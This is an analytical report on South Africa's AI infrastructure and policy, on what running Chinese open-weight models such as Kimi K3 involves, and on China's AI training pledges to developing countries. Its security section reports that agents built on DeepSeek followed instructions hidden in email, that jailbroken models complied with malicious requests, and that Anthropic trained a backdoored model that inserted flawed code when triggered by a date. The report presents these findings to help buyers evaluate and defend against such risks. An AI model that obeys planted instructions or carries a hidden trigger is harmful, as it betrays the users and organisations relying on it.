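Much of South Africa's computing power belongs to private companies. The country's best-known machine for public research has been Lengau, a supercomputer in Cape Town that the Centre for High Performance Computing opened in 2016. Its peak speed was about one thousand trillion calculations a second. A single Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, reaches about the same speed in the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. This comparison somewhat understates Lengau's power, because Lengau does more exact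 arithmetic for work such as climate simulation. Still, a scientific computer of that age is of little use for training a modern language model.

Private firms have started to fill the gap. In March 2025 Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data-centre company, announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa. At the World Bank's quoted prices for an advanced chip, these would cost $90 million to $120 million, excluding buildings and power. A local supplier keeps data in the country and under South African law.

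Electricity has been a serious weakness. The state power company, Eskom, imposed rotating power cuts on most days of 2023 because its ageing power stations kept breaking down, but supply improved greatly from the spring of 2024. Large data centres have backup generators and batteries, so power cuts raise their costs more than they interrupt service. A school or clinic that wants to run a model on its own computer usually has neither. Coal produces about four-fifths of the country's electricity, which makes heavy computing there unusually polluting.

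South Africa has strong universities but spends little on research. In the early 2020s it spent about 0.6 percent of economic output on research and development, compared with a government target of 1.5 percent. An evaluation body would compete with banks, universities and foreign companies for the country's few AI specialists, which may be one reason to share the work across BRICS.

South African developers have the most to add in languages. The country has twelve official languages, including sign language. In the 2022 census, about a quarter of people spoke mainly isiZulu at home, while fewer than one in ten spoke mainly English. In 2024 Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company, released InkubaLM, a small language model that covers isiZulu, isiXhosa and three other African languages. It has about 0.4 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's R1. A model that small can run on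 modest equipment and do useful jobs such as translation, but it can't match a large model's general knowledge. The obvious alternative is to adapt a large Chinese or American model with South African data, which would have to come from people who speak the languages.

South Africa's communications department published a framework for a national AI policy in August 2024. The framework sets goals for a future policy, such as better skills, more infrastructure and fair treatment of users, but it creates no regulator and gives nobody the power to inspect a model. South Africa was therefore asking BRICS for checks that the framework had not provided at home, which weakens its authority as a sponsor. Still, South Africa is a small market with good reason to prefer joint testing, because a large foreign company could more easily ignore it if it acted alone.

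### American, European and Indian partners

American companies supply much of the infrastructure that South African AI already uses. Amazon said in 2023 that it would spend about 30 billion rand on cloud services in the country by 2029, and Microsoft said in March 2025 that it would spend a further 5.4 billion rand by the end of 2027. Google opened its Johannesburg cloud region in 2024. The companies expect to charge customers for these services, but unlike Xi's AI proposals, their investments had sums and dates attached.

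The European Union announced a 4.7 billion euro investment package for South Africa in March 2025. Most of it was for clean energy, with some for transport, digital links and medicines. It was not an AI programme, but AI needs reliable power and connections.

South Africa and India were also set to work together on AI and critical minerals, according to Northeast Herald's *Modi–Ramaphosa mega meet*. Ramaphosa addressed a round table of Indian and South African business leaders in New Delhi on 12 September, SAnews reported. Indian and South African developers share some problems, including many languages and users with little money, so Indian developers' experience may transfer more easily than that of a Chinese factory programme.

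### The argument at home

Some South Africans criticised close ties with China before the AI offers. The Democratic Alliance (DA), which joined Ramaphosa's African National Congress in a coalition government in 2024, condemned naval exercises with China and Russia in 2023, while in opposition. It also objected when the government told Taiwan's representatives in 2024 to move their office out of Pretoria, the administrative capital. DA politicians see both as signs that South Africa favours Beijing despite professing neutrality, and that it is putting its relations with Western trading partners at risk.

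The split matters for AI because ministers from different parties share responsibility for it. Solly Malatsi, a DA minister, headed the communications department when it produced the 2024 policy framework. Nzimande, who handles scientific cooperation with China, is a former general secretary of the South African Communist Party. A cooperation agreement that Nzimande's ministry negotiated could therefore run into difficulty if it needed changes to data or telecoms rules.

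Critics have a more practical argument about trade. South Africa sells China mostly minerals, buys manufactured goods, and has a large trade deficit. The government shares this worry, and Ramaphosa raised the deficit with Xi in Beijing in September 2024. In New Delhi, he told the BRICS Business Forum that countries should build productive links between their economies as well as trade more. He repeated in his summit speech that mineral-producing countries should process their ores at home. AI could easily follow the same pattern, with South Africans providing data and subscription fees while the skilled work stays abroad. A Chinese model that local engineers could adapt would be better than one they could only rent, but they can adapt American open-weight models too.

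The government argues for working with China mainly because it would give South Africa a choice of suppliers. Washington cut aid to South Africa in early 2025 and imposed a 30 percent tariff on many of its goods that August, so officials had recent evidence that dependence on the United States was risky too. A Chinese alternative could also help them bargain with Amazon or Microsoft over prices and terms. This strategy works only if South African ministries can switch suppliers, which requires them to keep their data in standard formats and employ people who can run more than one company's models.

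## What can a developing country do with a Chinese open-weight model?

Developing countries can already download Chinese models without waiting for the BRICS open-source community. The strongest of these are in the Kimi series from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 and those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. K3 is the better example of what using such a model involves, because engineers have published more detail about running it.

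### What comes with the download

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, often parts of words. To produce each token, a computer multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by the model's weights. A user who has the weights can run the model with a free program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and needs nothing more from the developer.

Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and three pieces of training software, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The release did not include the training data, which few developers share. Without the data, outsiders can't rebuild the model or check what it learned about South Africa. They can still adapt the model in the usual way, by training it further on their own material.

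The licence matters most to companies that want to sell access to the model. Lv describes it as a modified version of the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot no longer calls it that and has tightened the terms. A business that offers models as a service must now sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. This rule would not apply to a university or a ministry, but it probably would apply to Cassava, the company planning to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, if it sold access to K3. Many smaller Chinese models come with fewer conditions. Alibaba released its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use.

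### Three ways to use it

An organisation that runs the model on its own machines keeps its data on site, and no foreign company can switch the model off. It still has to trust the software around the weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends a command with an option that lets code supplied with the model run on the user's server. A careful ministry would read that code first and keep the server off the internet.

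The second way is to rent, either by hiring chips by the hour and loading the weights or by paying a hosting company for each token. Either way, the data goes to the cloud company and comes under the laws of the countries where that company operates. Willison found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights. Most charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Moonshot.

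The largest American cloud companies may also host K3. In August, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue from the model, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). But in July a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, and the US Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot denied that this explained K3's performance. Sanctions could force American companies to drop K3 from their data centres in Johannesburg as well as in Virginia, though customers could move to a host elsewhere.

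The third way is to use Moonshot's own service. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) names a Beijing company as the provider, so Chinese law applies to it, including a 2017 law that obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. South Africa's data protection law also restricts sending personal information abroad, unless, for instance, the person consents or the recipient is under comparable rules. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). But supply is uncertain. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

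| | Own machines | Rented cloud | Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data goes | Stays with the user | The cloud company | A company in Beijing |
| Who can cut off access | Nobody can withdraw the copy, but chips and power come from suppliers | The cloud company or a government with power over it | Moonshot or the Chinese government |
| Price of a large Kimi model | Roughly $1 million or more for chips | $64 an hour for 32 older chips, or about $3 in and $15 out per million tokens (K3) | $2 in and $10 out per million tokens (K3.1 Pro) |

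Users can also lose access to American models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled them for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The government later lifted the controls on Fable, the version for general use. A hospital whose records system relied on Fable would have needed a replacement immediately, whereas one using downloaded weights could have kept its system running.

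### How much hardware it takes

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits (half a byte) each, so the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about ten of these chips.

The real minimum is higher. Hyperstack, a cloud company that ran K3 in July, measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes. Part of the difference is that the 4-bit format needs an extra scaling number for every block of 32 parameters. The weights alone need twelve H200s, and the chips also need memory to keep track of each conversation, which can run to a million tokens. The set-up guide in SGLang's *Kimi K3* therefore uses 16. A user who did the same reported in *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* that the weights took up 102.75 gigabytes on each chip, leaving about 38 for everything else.

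Newer chips have more memory, so vLLM recommends eight Nvidia B300s or AMD MI355Xs, compared with 32 of the older Nvidia H100s. SGLang also provides settings for Huawei's Ascend chips, so a user does not strictly need American hardware.

K3's design reduces the computation but not the memory it needs. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model uses 16 of its 896 component networks, known as experts, for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. The next token may need different experts, so the chips have to hold all of them in memory.

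Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for the 32 H100s. Renting them for a full year would cost about $560,000. At the price the World Bank gives for an advanced chip, buying 32 would cost $1 million to $1.3 million, and the buyer would still have to pay for servers, electricity and engineers.

Most organisations would do better to pay by the token than to rent chips. A question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs about one US cent at K3's usual price. Renting the 32 chips costs $1,536 a day, enough to buy about 146,000 such exchanges. A national tax service might handle that many a day, but a university department would not.

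A smaller model can fit on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, take up about 4 gigabytes. A clinic could use such a model to translate a leaflet or summarise notes during an internet outage, but it makes too many mistakes to rely on for a diagnosis.

### Adapting a small model to isiZulu

A team that wanted a good isiZulu model would start by creating a test. Fluent speakers would write a few hundred questions and translations, which the team would keep out of the training material. The team would then try several small models on the test, including Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, and choose the best.

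Next the team would need isiZulu text. Newspapers, broadcasters and Parliament have plenty, though the team may need permission to use it. Text from the web needs careful cleaning because a lot of it is poor machine translation. The grammar is also a difficulty because isiZulu can put a whole sentence into one word, such as "ngiyabathanda" ("I love them"). A model designed mostly around English and Chinese is likely to split that word into many tokens, so an isiZulu user pays more and waits longer for the same message.

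The team could train the model on this text cheaply with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one table of weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains two smaller tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. Together the two tables have 131,072 numbers, less than one percent as many as the original, so the work can fit on a single chip.

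The computing would cost very little. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of isiZulu would take 4.8 billion billion operations. An H100 chip running at a realistic 40 percent of its top speed would finish in a little over three hours, at a cost of about $7 at Hyperstack's rate of $2 per chip an hour. Even with dozens of failed attempts, the total would be a few hundred dollars.

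Paying people would cost far more. Fluent speakers would also have to write several thousand good example questions and answers on subjects such as social grants or clinic appointments. They would then test the model, and test it again after the team compressed it to fit on a laptop, because compression can worsen a model's performance in its weaker languages.

Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, has already adapted Qwen, a Chinese model, in this way to build its Sunflower models, which work in Uganda's languages. Farmers can use Sunflower to get advice in Luganda, according to Mail & Guardian's *The Global South's new AI architects* (2026), an opinion column that is very favourable to Chinese AI. The larger Sunflower model has 32 billion parameters, about one percent of K3's total, so a country can benefit from Chinese weights without a supercomputer.

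### The gap to closed models, and the alternatives

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models trail closed ones. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached first. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368. Epoch AI, using a different index, estimated an average gap of four months in early 2026.

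A delay of three or four months matters little for most public services, since a model that could sort tax queries in September can still do it in December. It matters more in computer security, where an attacker may be using the newest model. Raschka also cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the delay behind the best existing systems is probably longer.

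These figures are for models that need a rack of expensive chips. Models that run on a laptop are much further behind, though Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a good home computer matched the best systems within about a year of those systems' release.

A country that does not want a Chinese model has other choices. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. Raschka ranks it first among American open-weight models but 177 days behind the closed leaders, which is about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported that month. The chipmaker Nvidia offers Nemotron 3.5, which Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) presents as a break with the American habit of keeping models closed. Among models small enough to run on a laptop,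 Gemma is a serious competitor to Qwen, so an isiZulu project does not need to start from a Chinese model.

### Who is using them?

The best measurements of uptake are global. Chinese open models had 17.1 percent of worldwide downloads over a year, overtaking American models for the first time, according to a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face cited in *China's AI push finds footprint worldwide* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. Chatham House cites a press report that Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded nearly one billion times.

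Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. An automated system may download the same file hundreds of times, and one copy on a bank's server may serve thousands of people. These totals also do not show how many downloads were in Africa.

There is little evidence for Africa itself. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people there used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft had little reason to exaggerate a competitor's success, except perhaps to alarm American officials. But the estimate mainly covers DeepSeek's own chatbot, whose users send their questions to China, so it is weak evidence of how many Africans run Chinese weights themselves. Cheng describes a dozen programmers in a Nairobi warehouse using an AI model to recognise crop disease, and writes that similar businesses across the continent are turning to Chinese models,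 but doesn't say how many.

Some of the larger claims are wrong or impossible to check. The Mail & Guardian column puts Chinese open models at nearly 30 percent of global AI use and gives no source. The figure closely resembles one from a 2025 study of OpenRouter, where Chinese open models neared 30 percent of traffic in some weeks and averaged about 13 percent over the year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, and its traffic is a small part of global AI use.

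### Security and censorship

Most published tests cover the DeepSeek models of 2025. Newer Chinese models may do better, but the results show what a buyer should check. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, reported on DeepSeek models it had downloaded and run on its own servers. When testers used a common trick to get around the models' protections, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

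The second result matters more to an office that wants an AI agent to handle its email. An attacker can hide instructions in a message, such as an order to send out passwords, and the agent may follow them. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants other countries to buy American technology, so its methods deserve a close look. But the weights are public, so a South African university could repeat the tests.

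CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. Running a model outside China doesn't solve this, because developers train political limits into the weights (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

Political training may also affect the code a model writes. The American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write software and found serious flaws in 19 percent of the results. When the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial system in Tibet, the share rose to 27 percent. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accident of training than deliberate sabotage. Few programmers in South Africa will mention Tibet, but a user could not have guessed at the problem from the model's ordinary work.

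Users can remove some of the censorship by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, and published the new weights. But when Can Rager and colleagues later tested a smaller version of Perplexity's model, it answered freely at full precision and went back to refusing in line with Chinese censorship once compressed. Organisations with little money are the most likely to use compressed models, so they should test for censorship after compressing. Customers who use the model through a service in China can't retrain it.

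A user can't easily fix an agent's vulnerability to hidden instructions, but can limit the damage by denying it access to passwords and having a person approve its outgoing messages. American models need the same precautions because such attacks also work on them, though less often.

A deliberate backdoor would be the hardest fault to deal with. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Nobody appears to have found a planted backdoor in a major Chinese model, but it is impossible to rule one out by reading a model's weights, which can number 2.8 trillion. A ministry that used a model from any country to write code for a power station would need engineers to check the code.

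### Will China keep releasing weights?

In June and early July 2026, officials from China's commerce ministry met leading AI developers Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered both open and closed models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect. In May, Chinese legal experts had suggested a system in which developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or inside China.

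Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, argued in August that the Chinese government had not decided what to do about open releases. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi had called for openness but also for security and control. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and perhaps cloud customers. They also let foreign users supply their own computing power, which Chinese companies lack. Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would end the releases, because the state already watches the internet closely, but he thought a model capable of serious cyberattacks on Chinese interests could. Chinese models had not reached that level by the summer, when a joint American and British assessment found the leading ones well behind in hacking ability.

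Moonshot published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro after the meetings that Reuters described, which is the best evidence that the government had not imposed a general ban by early November. However, Reuters did not list Moonshot among the companies at the talks, and the government could still restrict future models.

A ban could not take back the copies people already have, but those copies would become outdated. By Raschka's measure, a model that nobody improves falls a day further behind every day. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. If it were the last open Chinese release, its users would be about 15 months behind by December 2027. They could then switch to Ergo's successors or other foreign models.

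### The American chip rule

The US government could also slow the supply of Chinese models by restricting developers' access to chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. A new rule closed this gap in US export controls on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department wants to stop companies from using such rentals to avoid its existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

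Under the rule, a supplier needs an American licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

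Moonshot reacted in the week of the announcement by abandoning a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The rule is about chips, so it doesn't directly affect a South African who has already downloaded K3. But with fewer chips, Moonshot may take longer to train its next model, and its own service may run short of capacity again. The shortage could also give Moonshot more reason to publish weights, because other companies would then run the model on their own machines.

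Part of the rule applies even where no Chinese company is involved. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to two BRICS members (Brazil and Indonesia), two partner countries (Malaysia and Thailand) and Singapore, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and meets certain conditions. This makes it easier for companies in these countries to rent from an American cloud than to build their own computing capacity. A Brazilian company that wants new Nvidia chips to run K3 itself must wait for Washington's approval, while Amazon can expand its São Paulo data centres under the exemption.

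The worldwide part of the rule still covers South Africa, even though the country is not one of the five. If Cassava's 3,000 chips were H100s, renting about a quarter of them to a Chinese company would reach the threshold. Running K3 for a South African ministry should not count, because the customer is South African. An agreement to share the revenue with Moonshot would make this less clear, because the rule covers computing provided "to or for" Chinese companies.

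## What training and scientific cooperation has China promised, and how much has been delivered?

Running and adapting an open-weight model takes skilled people, and China has promised to help train them. In July 2026, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026). He did not give a budget or say how China would divide the places. Wu (2026), reporting for the state broadcaster CGTN, quoted Danil Kerimi of the World Intellectual Property Organization's oversight committee, who called 5,000 "a real number that will have to be met".

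### How much is 5,000 places?

The pledge amounts to 1,000 places a year. If China shared them equally among about 130 developing countries, each would get seven or eight a year. If it shared them by population, South Africa would get about 60 over the five years, or roughly one per million people.

Most of the courses are also short. At ten days each, 5,000 places amount to 50,000 days of training, about the total time 70 students spend on two-year master's degrees.

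China should have little trouble reaching its training target. The Wuhan Research Institute of Posts and Telecommunications, a state-owned maker of telecoms equipment, already runs more than 50 foreign-aid courses a year. If each had 25 people, it could train 1,250 people a year. Officials could meet the target mostly by relabelling courses they would have held anyway, and Xi did not say whether the promised places would be in addition to existing ones.

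The Matsuo Lab at the University of Tokyo and the UN Development Programme plan to train 30,000 people in Africa in AI over three years, iAfrica reported. That is about 10,000 people a year, ten times China's figure for the whole developing world. Japan has promised another 500 places for "core AI specialists", according to the same report. Like China's figure, these are promises, and a place could mean anything from a few online lessons to months in a laboratory.

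### Ten days in Hangzhou

The first course under Xi's pledge opened in Hangzhou on 24 August. More than 30 African officials, business executives and representatives of international organisations attended, according to the Hangzhou government's *African participants explore digital technology applications in Hangzhou* (2026). That is less than one percent of the 5,000 pledged.

The organisers were the China-Africa Digital Technology Cooperation Center and a branch of China's foreign-aid agency. The agency's role suggests China's aid budget covered most of the cost, but the city did not name the funder or explain how the organisers chose the participants.

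The course covered AI, digital governance and smart manufacturing. Participants heard lectures and visited technology companies, factories and innovation parks in Hangzhou and Beijing. At one exhibition they watched robots make coffee, play chess, pick fruit and inspect a mock-up of a power tunnel. They asked what the machines cost, how to adapt them to local conditions and how much training operators would need. Many were most interested in uses for farming, electricity and infrastructure.

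A conference with business matchmaking followed on 28 August, when the centre also opened its own premises. One of its two buildings has exhibitions and a conference hall. The other has eight service counters where companies seeking to expand into Africa can get help with matters such as legal compliance, insurance and immigration, according to the Hangzhou government's *China-Africa Digital Technology Cooperation Center opens in Hangzhou* (2026). The city lists boosting Chinese digital exports among the centre's purposes, alongside Africa's digital transformation.

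Ten days of lectures and visits could give an official a better idea of what AI can do, a list of suppliers and some useful contacts, but that is too little time to learn to build or retrain a language model. It is too early to know what this group did with the knowledge and contacts they gained.

China has delivered the centre itself. Xi promised it at the 2024 summit of the Forum on China–Africa Cooperation (FOCAC), where Chinese and African leaders meet every three years, and it opened two years later. At the same summit he promised 20 digital demonstration projects and 60,000 training places for Africans in all subjects, so the AI places are a small addition to a larger programme.

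### Who gets a place, and what the courses teach

The Wuhan institute invited 25 officials from developing countries to its own course in Wuhan from 12 August to 1 September 2026, according to *发展中国家ICT技术推动下的数字经济转型研修班项目简介表*, an information sheet that Chile's development agency put online. Directors and more junior officials had to be under 45, and directors-general under 50. All had to speak English and be in good health, and the rules excluded pregnant women and people with serious physical disabilities. The sheet describes the institute's courses as foreign aid and directs participants to the Chinese embassy for any flight changes, so China probably paid for travel too.

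AI was only one of about 15 topics, which also included 5G, cloud computing, smart cities and "Xi Jinping Thought". Participants were to visit a supplier of "digital government" systems and the production lines of FiberHome, the institute's own equipment company. The group behind the course signed $1.78 billion of foreign contracts in 2025, so it had an interest in meeting officials who might influence what their governments buy.

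Officials probably did not count this course towards the 5,000, because it began 12 days before the Hangzhou course that the city called the first. But Xi's pledge has no published definition of an AI course, so a looser count could include it.

The science ministry's course in Shanghai that April was more academic. CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University, reports that 21 people from 12 countries, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda, spent two weeks there. The 18 lecturers covered subjects from steelmaking and healthcare to technical standards. At least five worked for companies, including ByteDance, the phone maker OPPO, FiberHome and the AI developer MiniMax, whose speaker specialised in commercial operations. Most of the rest were academics.

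The table compares five courses. "None reported" means that the organisers announced no result beyond attendance.

| Course | Backers | Participants | Length | Main subjects | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2025 | Foreign ministry | 37, from 35 countries | 6 days | AI strategy and governance | None reported |
| Shanghai, April 2026 | Science ministry | 21, from 12 countries | 15 days | AI in industry, standards, governance | Some interest in joint research |
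| Hangzhou, May 2026 | United Nations, China, Zhejiang Province | About 20 senior officials | 5 days | National AI strategies, small businesses | None reported |
| Wuhan, August 2026 | Chinese foreign aid | 25 planned | 21 days | Telecoms, cloud, AI | None reported |
| Hangzhou, August 2026 | Foreign-aid agency, China–Africa centre | More than 30 Africans | 10 days | AI, digital governance, manufacturing | Business matchmaking |

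### Workshops with the United Nations

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping countries build AI skills. Chinese officials say several of their workshops help carry out the resolution, but China hosts and largely runs most of them.

The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs organised the May 2026 workshop in Hangzhou for senior officials from Africa and the Asia-Pacific, with support from the Chinese government, Zhejiang Province and Zhejiang University. According to Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials*, participants were to examine how governments organise and regulate AI, with briefings from ministries and visits to the bodies that coordinate policy. The agenda also covered China's use of AI to support small firms and reduce poverty. The content suited the attendees, since senior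 officials drafting a national strategy can use a comparison of regulators immediately.

China's foreign ministry runs its own workshop series, and the second workshop, in May 2025, brought 37 representatives to Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the opening ceremony, Zambia's ambassador to the UN praised China's "humility and generosity", and a Kenyan official hoped to take home useful ideas, according to *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building* (Zhao, 2025). They spoke before most of the teaching had taken place, so their remarks are not evidence that the course worked.

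China promised in September 2024 to hold ten AI seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025, according to the Global Times, a state newspaper. On 20 October 2025, the foreign ministry opened what it called its third workshop, for officials and experts from 20 countries. China may still have reached ten if it counted other ministries' courses. In April 2025, the commerce ministry sponsored a seminar on AI and the media for participants from Kenya, Lesotho, Nigeria and elsewhere, Capital FM (2025) reported. The ministry also co-organised a two-week course on digital farming that autumn, with South Africans among the 27 participants. But the government does not appear to have published a list of the ten seminars, so outsiders can't confirm that it kept the promise.

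An earlier pledge to the Southeast Asian group ASEAN has a similar gap. In November 2022 China promised to train 1,000 people from ASEAN countries in digital skills within three years. The industry ministry's main programme for this, described in its *Introduction for China-ASEAN Digital Economy Seminar* (2023), had room for about 200 people a year, with a scholarship fund and Zhejiang Province covering the full cost for the first class. At that rate, it would train 600 people in three years, leaving 400 for other programmes to train.

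### Six regional centres, at very different stages

China has promised AI application centres with six partners: ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. The ASEAN centre is by far the most advanced, largely because work on it began before the pledge. China's planning agency and the regional government of Guangxi launched construction in Nanning, near the Vietnamese border, in September 2025. The centre is meant to provide computing infrastructure, open-source platforms and training.

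Nanning already had a centre with almost the same name, probably an earlier form of the same project. China Daily's *China-ASEAN AI Center secures over 60 projects* (2025) reports that the centre had signed 51 projects in China and 16 in ASEAN countries by the end of August 2025, though signed projects are not necessarily running. Guangxi officials have since cited Xi's pledge as a reason for more AI cooperation with Vietnam.

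In May 2026 China's industry ministry opened a second China–ASEAN AI centre, this one in Beijing, according to SESEC's *New China-ASEAN AI Cooperation Mechanism Launched in Beijing*. Southeast Asian officials now have to deal with two centres that answer to different parts of the Chinese government.

The African Union's centre has no announced host. The China–Africa centre in Hangzhou would be an obvious choice. Another candidate is the Africa Digital Empowerment and Innovation Hub, which the UN Development Programme and a research academy under China's industry ministry agreed to design in June 2025. For BRICS, China could extend the existing China–BRICS AI centre. The Arab, Latin American and Shanghai Cooperation Organisation centres do not appear to have published budgets or opening dates under the July pledge. China has not said who will pay to run the six centres or whether its partners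 will help choose the projects.

### Joint research

Joint research could build a country's own abilities more than a study tour would, because both sides have to do some of the work. Xinhua's *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026) reports that the African Disaster Mitigation Research Center in Egypt and Fudan University have jointly developed remote-sensing technology and set up a disaster-monitoring research platform. Xinhua did not report how accurate the system was or whether the partners had shared their data, which other African researchers would need to build on the system.

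MAZU, China's AI system for severe-weather warnings, is closer to everyday use. Xi promised in July to help 30 countries adopt it. China News Service's *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (2026) describes a dockworker in Djibouti who now gets storm warnings 24 hours ahead. One man's story in state media proves little, but this programme would be unusually easy to evaluate. A national weather office could compare MAZU's warnings with the storms that arrived and with the forecasts it used before.

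The Belt and Road plan for AI innovation, which Li Xiuquan mentioned in September, is harder to judge because he gave no budget or targets. Xi did set targets for an older Belt and Road science plan in 2017, when he promised to train 5,000 foreign scientists, engineers and managers within five years and set up 50 joint laboratories. A 2023 government white paper reported more than 50 laboratories, and more than 16,000 technicians and managers trained since 2013. China therefore probably met both targets, at least by its own count, so it will probably also fill the 5,000 AI places. The white paper does not include information on the trainees' later careers.

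Joint papers by Chinese and African AI researchers would be better evidence than attendance, but they would mostly reflect longer study in China rather than short courses. China's education ministry counted 81,562 African students in the country in 2018. Someone who spent four years on a doctorate in Wuhan is far more likely to publish with Chinese colleagues than an official who spent three weeks there. No published study appears to link the recent AI courses to joint papers or new datasets.

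### Do the courses do more than advertise Chinese technology?

China News Service argues that poorer countries need skilled people even more than they need chips and data, and that training lets them adapt the technology themselves. That is a good argument for training in general, but the strongest argument for short courses is that a few officials make decisions that affect millions of people. If one of the South Africans on the farming course later stopped a ministry from buying an unsuitable system, that could easily save more than the seminar cost.

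Critics object that these courses mainly promote Chinese products and ways of governing. The factory visits in Wuhan and the Hangzhou centre's services for companies expanding into Africa support this criticism. So does Mi's favourable account of the foreign ministry's workshops in *BRI meets AI* (2025), which reports that many participants particularly valued examples of Chinese companies' AI at work in Belt and Road countries. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, published by IDSA, a defence institute funded by the Indian government, adds that wider cooperation gives China varied data and a place to test its technology. India competes with China for influence in these countries, but the course programmes show that promotion is part of the design.

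American companies do much the same. Microsoft, which sells cloud services to South Africans, said in January 2025 that it would train a million of them in AI and related skills by 2026. A supplier's course can still be useful, particularly if officials hear from several competing suppliers.

Countries that buy Chinese technology do not necessarily copy Chinese policy. IDSA cites reports that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines bought Chinese digital equipment but drew on their own traditions and on European and UN proposals when they wrote their rules. This evidence covers only equipment, and training might have a different effect because it targets the officials who write the rules.

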